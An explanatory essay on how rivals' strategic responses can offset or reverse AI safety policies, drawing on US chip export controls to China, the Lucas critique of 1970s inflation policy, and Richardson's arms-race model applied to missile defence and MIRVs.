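# How rivals' responses can cancel or reverse AI safety policies: the Lucas critique, self-altering forecasts and arms races

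## How other people's responses can cancel or reverse a policy

Policies meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer also change what rival companies and governments do, and those changes can cancel a policy's benefit or leave the world less safe than before. In October 2022, for example, the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI training chips to China. Chinese companies turned partly to renting such chips in data centres abroad, most of all in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress estimates that the rented chips supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power by late 2026, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

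An intervention is any deliberate step meant to lower the risk from AI, such as a law, an export control, a limit that a company sets for itself, a research result or a public warning. Its direct effect is what it would do if others changed their behaviour only to comply with it. A strategic response is any other change of behaviour that another party makes in its own interest because of the intervention. For example, if the US bans exports of an AI chip to China, the direct effect is that Nvidia stops shipping it there. A Chinese customer who then rents the same chip in Malaysia is responding strategically.

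These responses need not involve wrongdoing. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists the usual ways regulated companies respond to a rule, which are to reduce their formal exposure to it without reducing the harm, move work across borders, pass risk on to customers, or replace a regulated practice with a less visible one. The paper treats these responses as rational adaptation to competition. The renting fits that description, since it was mostly legal until November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions.

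### The accounting

The net effect of an intervention has two parts:

net effect = direct effect + (change in rivals' behaviour) × (harm per unit of that change)

The offset ratio $R$ is the harm that other people's responses add, divided by the policy's direct benefit $B$. The net effect is $B(1-R)$, which is negative when the policy does more harm than good.

Suppose a safety rule would prevent 10 units of harm if rivals didn't respond. (The unit could be expected accidents or months of a dangerous programme's progress, as long as it stays the same throughout.) Rivals respond by moving four projects to a country without the rule, and each move adds 1 unit of harm. The moves add 4 units in total, so the rule still prevents 6 overall, and the offset ratio is 0.4, a partial offset. Now suppose the same four projects escape all oversight in their new home, so that each move adds 3.25 units.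 The moves then add 13 units, so the rule increases harm by 3 overall, and the offset ratio is 1.3. The number of projects moved is the same in both cases, so the rule backfires in the second only because each project is more dangerous.

A ratio of 1 is full offset. A ratio above 1 is a reversal, meaning that the outcome is worse, by the intervention's own aim, than if nobody had tried it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, define reversal formally for a game between two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use. Write $\beta(\theta)$ for the safety level the two companies arrive at when the law sets a minimum standard $\theta$. Regulation backfires if there is some $\theta > 0$ for which $\beta(\theta) < \beta(0)$, so that the product ends up less safe than with no standard at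 all. They prove that such games exist, but the proof doesn't establish how often real markets resemble them.

The words "by the intervention's own aim" exclude costs that do not work against that aim. The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance. Nvidia's lost revenue is a real cost of the policy, but it does not offset that aim unless it somehow gives China more computing power.

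Responses can also strengthen a policy. If customers prefer the safer product and rivals copy it, removing another 5 units of harm, the net effect rises to 15 and the ratio is −0.5. Something like this may have happened in late November 2026, after the rule on rented chips. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reported Nvidia's announcement that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use a tool that verifies the chips' location. But Nvidia was also facing a scandal over chips reaching China, and its chief executive was about to be questioned in Congress, so it is hard to know how much the rule influenced the announcement.

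Energy economists have long used almost the same scale to measure the rebound effect. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, by Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, gives the example of people who drive more after buying a more efficient car, and traces the worry about outright "backfire" to the economist William Stanley Jevons in 1865. Wikipedia's *Rebound effect (conservation)* divides the scale at the same points, from below 0 (savings larger than expected) to above 1 (backfire). Researchers writing for the Environmental Defense Fund put a plausible upper bound on the effect at around 60% of the expected savings, with most studies finding less.

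Applying that ceiling to AI would be a mistake. Drivers have no stake in whether a fuel-economy policy succeeds, but a government that sees a chip control as an attempt to hold it back has a strong reason to defeat the control, and may spend heavily to do so.

### Three routes to an offset

A relation that officials measured under the old policy can break under the new one, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The 2022 chip rule covered processors that passed a threshold for processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. According to Fortune (2023), the White House chose the second test because chips with such fast connections are uniquely suited to being networked in data centres. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported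 that Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, a substitute for its A100 chip with the connection cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Connection speed no longer separated the chips that worried Washington from the rest. An analyst whom Reuters quoted called the A800 a clear downgrade for large data centres, so the rule still had some direct effect. Nvidia had known since August that Washington was restricting the A100, and the A800 went into production that quarter, so the company was probably preparing before the full rule appeared in October.

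A reflexive prediction is a forecast that changes the conduct it describes. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts. People who believe such an estimate have a reason to hurry, and if enough of them do, the gap between the two countries changes, even without a new law.

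A rival can also react directly to another's move, as states do in an arms race. Theorists describe the strength of this reaction with a reaction slope. In January 2026 Washington cleared the way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a strong chip though not its best. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) relays press reports that Beijing had been urging companies to use Chinese chips, and that officials told some of them they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. Washington had loosened its restrictions, but the Chinese reaction still worked against the change.

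### Adaptation and plain failure

Many policies disappoint even when nobody responds to them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. In May, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* recounts. The rule therefore never had a direct effect for rivals to offset. A policy can also disappoint because the theory behind it is wrong. If dangerous capabilities depended mostly on clever algorithms and hardly at all on chips, even a perfectly enforced chip control would do little for safety.

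Plain failure shrinks a policy's direct effect, while adaptation by others adds a separate harm. A rule that should have brought a benefit of 10 may bring only 6 because the inspectors never came, or because rivals found a substitute that did 4 units of harm, and an observer who sees only the 6 cannot tell which. One useful test is to ask whether the policy would still have disappointed if every other party had carried on as its designers assumed. If so, the fault lies in the policy or its enforcement.

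Real cases mix weak enforcement with adaptation. In 2025 the US had just eight export-control officers stationed around the world, with one for all of Southeast Asia, according to Mint. More funding can fix this shortage, and the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026. But an indictment alleges that when an officer visited a Southeast Asian warehouse in December 2025 to check on a company's Nvidia servers, the company showed the officer dummy machines with stickers peeled from the real servers, which it had sent to China. If so, the company had adapted to the inspection itself. More officers will mean more checks, but companies will presumably also get better at deceiving inspectors.

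### The parties and what they compete over

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their Chinese challengers include large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours put the Chinese companies' best models about six and a half months behind. All these companies have commercial reasons to want some interventions and resist others, so their claims about policy need to be read with that in mind. For example, Anthropic calls the US chip controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese models are close behind because of talent, loopholes and the copying of American work. Anthropic may be right, but it competes with the companies that the controls restrain.

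Nvidia is the dominant chip maker. Huawei is China's main hope of replacing it, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The US government regulates chips mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, though the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule. The Chinese government can subsidise its own industry and steer what its companies buy.

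Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes access to it as a key determinant of how fast AI progresses, which is why governments try to control it. Chips are also physical objects, so customs officers can count them.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it once other people have copies. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models were already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track.

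In distillation, a developer prompts a more capable model, collects its answers and trains another model on them, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. Companies do this legitimately with their own models. A company that does it to a competitor's model without permission gains part of what the competitor used its compute to learn, without needing access to the model's parameters.

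### Four questions for every case

An intervention's exposure is how much its net effect depends on the responses of parties with the motive and the means to counter it. Answering four questions shows how exposed an intervention is.

1. Who can respond, and why would they? The party that a policy targets is seldom the only one with a motive. Chinese labs want compute, but Nvidia also had about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk in 2022, and data-centre owners in Malaysia had built much of their business around Chinese tenants. A motive without means counts for little. Many Chinese companies would gladly buy a domestic equal to Nvidia's best chip if Huawei could make enough of them.

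2. What does the response cost, and how long does it take? CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model in the middle of a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Building a chip industry takes many years. Timing matters on the policymaker's side too. Companies asked for longer notice of the 2022 chip controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts before the rule took hold.

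3. How dangerous is the substitute behaviour? This is the harm per unit in the formula, the term that turned 4 into 13 above. A rented chip in Malaysia sits in a known building whose owner fears American penalties. A smuggled chip in China does not. Some people in the industry told Mint that the November 2026 rule may lead smaller companies with only Chinese customers to drop out of sight and smuggle their chips instead. If many did so, the rule could cut the total amount of compute reaching Chinese labs and still make what remained harder to watch.

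4. What does the evidence say about the size of the offset? Usually less than the headline numbers suggest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips' worth of compute by the end of 2025, counting in units of Nvidia's H100, and the top of that range is more than five times the bottom. For rented compute, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives about a fifth of China's supply; its authors had put the figure at more than a third in April, before they built a new model.

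Even if we knew exactly what share of China's AI compute came from rental and smuggling, we would also need to know how much compute China would have had without controls to calculate the offset ratio, and nobody has observed that. According to Institute for Progress figures in Mint, 24% of China's AI compute comes from rental and 22% from smuggling. If China's present total is 100 units, 46 came through those two channels and 54 did not. If China would have had 300 units without controls, the direct effect was a loss of 246 units and the responses recovered 46, a ratio of about 0.19. If it would have had only 120, the direct loss was 66 and the ratio is about 0.7. The totals of 300 and 120 are invented, and the calculation assumes that none of the renting would have happened without controls.

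Estimates of distillation have the same problem. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress analysis in which America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months, and distillation removes roughly half of that lead. These figures don't establish an offset ratio of 0.5 for export controls, because the compute advantage also reflects American technology companies' far higher spending, and Chinese labs would have had some reason to distil American models even if they could have bought every chip they wanted.

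## Inflation policy in the 1970s and the Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of British data from 1861 to 1957, in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists call this pattern the Phillips curve. Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, drew a version for the United States with price inflation in place of wage growth. They suggested that, at least in the short run, a government might treat the curve as a menu and choose less unemployment in exchange for more inflation. The large statistical models that economists used to advise governments contained the same trade-off. US inflation rose from 1.2% in 1962 to 5.8% in 1970, and in the following decade inflation and unemployment were both high.

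Historians disagree about how much the menu had to do with this. *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, by Forder, reviews what economists wrote about the paper during the 1960s and finds that they did not read it as a case for inflation. But the menu has a theoretical problem regardless of who is to blame for the 1970s, and simple arithmetic is enough to show it.

### The arithmetic

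In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. When prices outrun the wages that workers have agreed to, companies find it profitable to hire. Once workers see the inflation coming, they ask for wages that keep up with it, and the extra hiring stops. Suppose the relation, in percentages, is

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

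For many years people expect inflation of 2%, and actual inflation varies between 1% and 3%, so unemployment moves between 6.5% and 5.5%. An economist who fits a line to these years gets a perfect fit with unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. (The 7 is the original 6 plus half of the expected 2, but nobody could tell this from the data because expectations never changed.) According to this line, inflation of 6% would keep unemployment at 4% permanently.

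The government raises inflation to 6%. While people still expect 2%, unemployment falls to 4%, so the economist seems to be right. Then people come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 6%. The direct benefit was a 2-point fall in unemployment, and the public's response cancelled all of it, so the offset ratio is 1. If the government then cuts inflation back to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 8% until their expectations adjust.

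Re-estimating the line doesn't help. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, describes an example of this kind from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Economists who refit the line after the change find that its constant has risen. With the numbers above, the new line is 9 − 0.5 × inflation. If they attribute the rise to an outside shock, they will advise the government that it can still have 4% unemployment, now with 10% inflation, and they will be wrong again for the same reason.

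### What Lucas claimed

The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), generalised the point to almost every relation in the models of the time. Those models had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy, $\varepsilon$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is a list of numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data. To compare policies, they put different values of $x$ into the model and kept $\theta$ the same.

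Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises decisions that depend on what people expect the government to do later. If policy follows a rule $\lambda$, then $\theta$ is a function of that rule, $\theta(\lambda)$, and a new rule changes the outcome both through $x$ and through people's behaviour. He concluded that simulations with the existing models could in principle give no useful information about the effects of alternative policies. He accepted that the same models were good at short-term forecasting, but thought this was no evidence that they were useful for choosing policy.

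The first of Lucas's three examples is consumption. People spend according to the income they expect over the long run, which they have to guess from their recent pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family spends 90% of what it considers lasting income and treats 40% of any unexplained rise as lasting. If its income rises by $1,000 without explanation, it spends an extra $360 in the first year. A model fitted to such families would predict the same $360 for a government payment. But if the government announces a permanent payment of $1,000 a year and the family believes it, the family spends an extra $900 straight away. Lucas shows that the model's forecasting error fades over time if the payment is constant, but never fades if the payment grows at a steady rate.

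The second example is the investment tax credit, which lets companies deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that companies expect any tax change to last. But when governments use the credit against recessions, they mean it to be temporary, so that companies hurry to buy before it ends. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. Switching it on raises the stock of equipment that companies want by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit assumption implies, partly because companies hold back in the years without a credit, expecting it to return. Lucas thought more realistic delays would lower the figure somewhat. Expectations make the policy stronger in this case, so the critique is a reason to distrust the old estimate, which could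 be too high or too low, rather than a general reason to expect an offset.

The third example is the Phillips curve itself. Sellers see the price of their own product, and can't tell at once whether it has risen because customers want more of it or because all prices are rising. They compromise, and treat a fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of any surprise as a real improvement in their own market. Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, sellers treat half of a surprise as real and increase production accordingly. If an erratic inflation policy makes $\sigma^2$ four times as large, the fraction drops to a fifth. So policy can change the slope of the curve as well as its position.

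### Why better statistics on old data do not help

More data from the old period would only pin down the 7 and the 0.5 more precisely, and both numbers were already correct for that period. Lucas was comparing the true structure before a policy change with the true structure after it, and he was careful to say that his complaint was not about errors in estimating the old structure.

Richer equations have the same problem. An economist might add past inflation to the regression to try to capture expectations. In one of Lucas's cases, where inflation varies at random around a constant average, the extra terms don't improve the fit. In another they do, but the coefficients add up to a lasting trade-off between inflation and output, even though a permanent rise in inflation has no effect on output in the economy that generated the data. Economists had also used most of the major models to test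 whether permanent inflation lowers unemployment, and every model tested implied that it does. Lucas considered these tests irrelevant because the models held $\theta$ fixed from the start.

Lucas also noticed that forecasters didn't treat the parameters $\theta$ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted the constants whenever recent errors all ran in the same direction. These practices kept forecasts for the next quarter accurate while the underlying relations drifted. As a result, Phillips curves roughly predicted the first phase of that period's inflation but missed the unfavourable shift that followed.

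### Lucas's remedy and its weakness

The remedy is to estimate $\theta(\lambda)$, the way behaviour depends on the policy rule. This means modelling what people want and what constrains them, assuming that a new policy changes neither, and then working out what they would do under it. Lucas thought this could work only for rules that the public knows and understands. Officials who want to predict how citizens will respond, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence". He thought no model could predict how people would respond to a series of unannounced decisions.

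Economists call these underlying quantities "deep" parameters. The weakness of the remedy is that they may change too, as tastes and technology do. *Are Deep Parameters Stable* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 2003) developed tests of whether small models of the economy stay the same when policy changes. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) reports that Estrella and Fuhrer rejected stability for a model built around forward-looking behaviour, and that other researchers did so for two more models of the kind developed in answer to Lucas. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the blog Uneasy Money, adds that the new models assume an economy in equilibrium, so their forecasts will also go wrong if the economy was nearer to equilibrium in the years that supplied the estimates than in the years being forecast.

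Goodhart's law is closely related to the Lucas critique and often confused with it. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. If a central bank steers by one measure of money, for example, banks can move funds into forms that the measure leaves out. Goodhart's law applies when an official targets a measure, while the Lucas critique requires only that people look ahead. Companies that rush to buy equipment before a tax credit ends are looking ahead, but they aren't gaming a statistic. Nvidia's A800, a chip designed to fall just below the American limit on connection speed, is an example of both.

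### How much the critique matters in practice

Sims accepted the logic of the Lucas critique but called it a "cautionary footnote" to ordinary policy analysis. He argued that governments hardly ever choose a permanent new rule. They carry out a rule that changes slowly, and the public already knows that policy varies. Officials can influence expectations only by doing or announcing something, so past data on what followed their actions already include the effect of changed expectations. He compared this to a tax on peanuts. Its effect depends on both supply and demand, but someone who has seen what earlier peanut taxes did to prices can predict the effect of the next one without separating the two. This is a good answer for actions that resemble earlier ones but a weak one for actions without precedent, such as the first peanut tax.

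Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, gave a way to calculate this. In their theoretical economy, the central bank is in one of two regimes, with average money growth of about 3% or 13% a year. The public can't observe the regime and has to infer it from the bank's actions. Leeper and Zha separate the direct effect of an action, with beliefs about the regime held fixed, from the further effect of people starting to think the regime has changed. They then try several monetary expansions. The first two columns of figures show the effects on output after four years, as multiples of the normal variation in direct effects. Dividing one by the other gives the offset ratio.

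| Expansion | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small push every month for four years | +3.45 | −3.50 | 1.01 |
| Half that push | +1.61 | −0.63 | 0.39 |
| Full push, but high-growth regimes usually last one year instead of ten | +3.45 | −1.20 | 0.35 |
| Full push, with the two regimes much closer together | +3.32 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

In the first case, the public's confidence that the old regime is still in place falls from 98% to 4%, and the gain in output disappears. With a four-month burst twelve times as strong, which adds up to the same total, people are almost certain for a few months that the regime has changed. When the burst ends, they return to their old belief, and after four years little of either effect remains. Small, persistent actions therefore upset a forecast more than large, brief ones, which Leeper and Zha present as a new finding.

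They call an intervention modest if its direct effect stays well inside two standard deviations of what policy surprises normally cause. In US data from 1959 to 1998, they found that many of the changes the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, routinely considers are modest but still large enough to matter for the economy. Harrison (2014) later argued that economists should apply the same test to forward guidance, in which a central bank announces its likely future policy.

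Other economists looked for the instability that Lucas had predicted. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited his paper and found virtually no evidence in support of the critique. They also tested the critique on British demand for money and rejected it in that case. The survey is weaker evidence against the critique than it seems, because few people had tested it. Eight years later, Estrella and Fuhrer still complained that little effort had gone into doing so.

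In a 2005 journal article, Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead, so that the Lucas critique holds by construction. Halfway through each simulation, he changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had changed its own around 1980. He then fitted a simple backward-looking model to each half and applied a standard test for a difference between them, repeating this 5,000 times for each set-up. The test wrongly finds a difference about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With the policy change, it found one in a median of 6% of runs across set-ups, and in at most 15.8%. The fitted coefficients also hardly changed. In economies where spending reacted about twice as strongly to interest rates, the test found a difference in up to 45% of runs. Rudebusch warned that a model that stays stable under policy changes of the historical size may still be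 unsuitable for judging policies outside that experience.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the standard test is too weak. It assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the policy change, but the Federal Reserve's tougher policy under Paul Volcker also made the economy calmer, and the smaller errors made the shift in the coefficients harder to detect. In their simulations, the uncorrected test found the shift in output and inflation at most 10% of the time, and a corrected version found it about five times as often. On US data from 1960 to 2005, the corrected test found breaks in output, inflation and interest rates, while the uncorrected test missed the breaks in output and inflation. The correction made less difference when they simulated a milder policy change, so part of the disagreement is about how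 drastic the Volcker change was. The evidence is consistent with the critique mattering little for routine policy adjustments but a good deal for a change of regime.

### What carries over to AI policy

Several numbers that AI policymakers rely on come from a period whose rules they now want to change. For example, the estimate that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones dates from a time when Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad and train their models on the answers of American models. An official who closes off both and assumes that the lag will stay the same or grow by some simple proportion is making the same mistake as policymakers who expected the old Phillips curve to hold after they changed inflation policy.

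The compute needed for a given capability has the same problem. A law that covers models above some amount of training compute assumes that less compute will continue to mean less capability. That relation was observed when the leading companies could usually get more capability by buying more chips. A company that can't buy them, or wants to stay under the threshold, has more reason to look for methods that need less compute.

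Compliance rates may be the least reliable of the three. If nearly all companies pass inspection while the US has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, we learn little about how many would pass honestly with ten officers. The company that allegedly showed an officer dummy servers would have counted as compliant.

An AI intervention would be modest if it gave rivals no reason to think the regime had changed. Moving a reporting deadline by a month or making an audit somewhat longer would probably qualify. The October 2022 chip controls did not, because they gave Chinese companies good reason to plan for a future without the best American chips. Leeper and Zha's result about persistence suggests that a small tightening every year could eventually have much the same effect. It also suggests that a short, sharp restriction with a believable end date might disturb rivals' plans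 less, but I put limited weight on that. People in their model can drop a mistaken belief without consequence, whereas a government that has started building chip factories will probably finish them. Leeper and Zha also had almost forty years of monthly data for judging what counts as normal. AI regulation has only a few years of irregular decisions, so calling an intervention modest is mostly a matter of judgement.

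The biggest difference between Lucas's case and AI policy is who responds. Lucas's public consists of many small households and companies, none of which can change policy by its own reaction. AI policy draws responses from a few large companies and governments that bargain and retaliate. A household that expects inflation asks for higher wages but cannot threaten the central bank. Beijing, however, can restrict purchases of a chip that Washington has just cleared for sale, partly to influence what Washington does next.

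This weakens the case for announcing policy in advance. Advance notice makes households easier to predict, but it gives a rival time to stockpile, which is why the Commerce Department rejected a longer delay to its chip rules. Sims pointed out that in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, it is cautious to assume that the opponent knows your strategy and plays its best reply, since any mistake it makes then helps you. He denied that this reasoning applies between a government and its own public. It comes closer to applying between Washington and Beijing over chips, though not over accidents, where both could lose. Rivals of this size also respond to each other, so Washington's next rule will depend on how Beijing answered the last one.

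## Missile defence, extra warheads and the arms-race model

In the 1960s the US was developing an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defence, which would use rockets to shoot down incoming Soviet missiles. Its direct effect would have been fewer American deaths in a nuclear war. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, came to believe that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles until the defence was useless.

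In a speech on 18 September 1967, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara said that a heavy defence of the whole country would give the Soviets a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. In other words, he expected an offset ratio of 1. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes his more general conclusion: "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race."

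In the same speech McNamara announced a thin missile defence aimed at China. Halperin's *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* examines this puzzling decision as a product of bureaucratic and domestic politics. McNamara had also helped to drive the process he now deplored. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to take a reasonable estimate of the strategic weapons the country needed, double it and buy that many. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), he still said that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case" about the enemy. When both sides plan like this, each side's safety margin becomes part of the other's worst case, and both margins can grow even if neither side intends to attack.

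### From missiles to warheads

The US already had a way to overwhelm a Soviet missile defence. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) lets one missile release several nuclear warheads, each aimed at a different target, so the defender needs many more interceptors. The US had capped its land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054, but MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads those missiles carried. The US began deploying MIRVs in 1970.

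In May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. An accompanying five-year agreement capped the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) shows that American officials had foreseen this problem. Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

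The Nixon administration was content with those channels because it was ahead in them. One of its officials counted about 5,900 American warheads on the permitted missiles, compared with 3,700 Soviet ones, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, expected the lead to last for the term of the agreement. But the Soviets began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force.

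The cap on launchers held, but each launcher could do more harm, and the extra warheads were more dangerous than the extra launchers they replaced. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one enemy missile in its silo, so an attacker gains little by trading one for one. A missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several, so whichever side fires first in a crisis gains an advantage.

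### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for this kind of competition while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in their usual form:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the levels of arms of countries A and B, and the left-hand sides are how fast those levels change. The term $ky$ is A's reaction to B's arms. The term $-ax$, which Richardson called fatigue, is the slowing effect of the cost of A's own arms. The constant $g$ is grievance, which pushes A to arm regardless of what B does. The terms $lx$, $-by$ and $h$ are the corresponding terms for B.

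The levels stop changing when both left-hand sides are zero, which gives

$$x = \frac{bg + kh}{ab - kl}, \qquad y = \frac{ah + lg}{ab - kl}$$

If A adds one unit and keeps it, B eventually changes its own level by $l/b$, which is B's reaction slope. A's slope is $k/a$. If both slopes are positive, B's increase leads A to add a further $kl/ab$, which leads B to add more, and so on. Each of A's additions is $kl/ab$ times its previous one, so the additions shrink and the two countries settle down when $ab > kl$, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. If $kl$ is larger, the additions grow and both sides keep arming until something outside the equations, such as bankruptcy or war, stops them.

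With positive slopes, the other side responds to restraint by reducing its own arms. If $a = b = 1$, $k = l = 0.5$ and $g = h = 1$, both sides settle at 2. If A's grievance then falls to 0.4, A settles at 1.2 and B at 1.6, a total reduction of 1.2. Had B stayed at 2, A would have settled at 1.4, a reduction of only 0.6. The offset ratio is therefore −1 if every unit of arms is equally dangerous.

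Stability is harder to achieve with more competitors. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. Suppose every fatigue term is 1 and each country reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them would be stable, because the product of their fatigue terms, 1, is greater than the product of their reaction strengths, 0.36. With three, each country reacts to two rivals, and if all three arm equally, the combined pull of 1.2 is stronger than fatigue. A competition among several AI companies could therefore escalate without limit even if a study of any two of them found that pair stable.

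### When restraint makes things worse

A rival may also do the opposite of what A does. When A cuts back, B may see a chance to take the lead, pick up A's customers or hire its staff. To represent this, let $l = -0.4$, so that B expands when A contracts. Let $k = 0$, because A has chosen its level and will keep to it, and let $a = b = h = 1$. B then settles at $y = 1 - 0.4x$.

Suppose also that each unit of B's effort is three times as dangerous as a unit of A's, perhaps because B takes fewer precautions. Total danger is then $x + 3y$.

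| | A's effort | B's effort | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's restraint | 1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| After A's restraint | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

A has halved its effort, but the world is slightly more dangerous. A's cut reduced harm by 0.5, and B's extra 0.2 units added 0.6, which gives an offset ratio of 1.2. Because B replaced less than half of what A gave up, an observer who counted only total activity would have called the policy a success.

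The general condition is short. Write $w$ for the danger of one unit of B's effort relative to one of A's. If A cuts one unit, the direct benefit is 1 and B adds $|l|/b$ units, each with danger $w$. The offset ratio is $w|l|/b$, and restraint backfires when

$$w\,|l| > b$$

If B were only twice as dangerous as A, the same cut would have a ratio of 0.8 and would still help.

B also takes time to respond. In the example, with time in years, total danger falls to 2.3 as soon as A cuts back, returns to 2.8 after about 21 months and then rises slowly towards 2.9. Someone who evaluated the policy after one year would report a clear improvement. Ending the restraint then would not preserve the gain, because B's extra effort persists for a while after A resumes. Over the long run, a temporary cut also does net harm in this model. The early gain is still worth having if A can use the time for something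 lasting, such as a negotiated limit on both sides.

### Evidence against a simple spiral

These numbers are invented, and the historical evidence on real slopes is poor. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) found that American forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers were mostly too low, whereas the popular version of the theory assumes that each side overestimates the other and overbuilds, so both arm faster and faster. He compared 51 forecasts made from 1962 to 1971 with what the Soviets had deployed by 1972. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two cases, and even the top reached the true number in only nine. Excluding launchers already complete or under construction, the Soviets had added three times as many intercontinental missiles as the mid-range forecasts implied. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic forces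 had fallen from its 1956 to 1961 level.

The 51 forecasts aren't independent tests. They come from about ten years of annual statements on the same few Soviet programmes, so one mistaken belief about Soviet intentions could account for most of the errors. American analysts later erred in the other direction. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) finds that the US seriously overestimated what the Soviet missile force could do in the 1970s.

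Wohlstetter's broader objection has held up better. He argued that an exaggerated threat can discourage a response by making it look futile, and that a side may be tempted to act if it expects its rival to do nothing. As an example of the first effect, McNamara rejected a heavy missile defence because he expected such a large Soviet reply. The second effect corresponds to the negative slope in the table above.

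He was less convincing when he denied that there could be a race between countries "moving in quite different directions", because Richardson's equations allow one. With the matching numbers used earlier, if A starts at 3 and B at 0.5, A's level falls and B's rises. Each side is still reacting positively to the other, but A began above the settled level and B below it. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the US had ten times as many long-range missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A decade of falling American budgets and rising Soviet numbers is roughly what we would expect if the Soviets were catching up.

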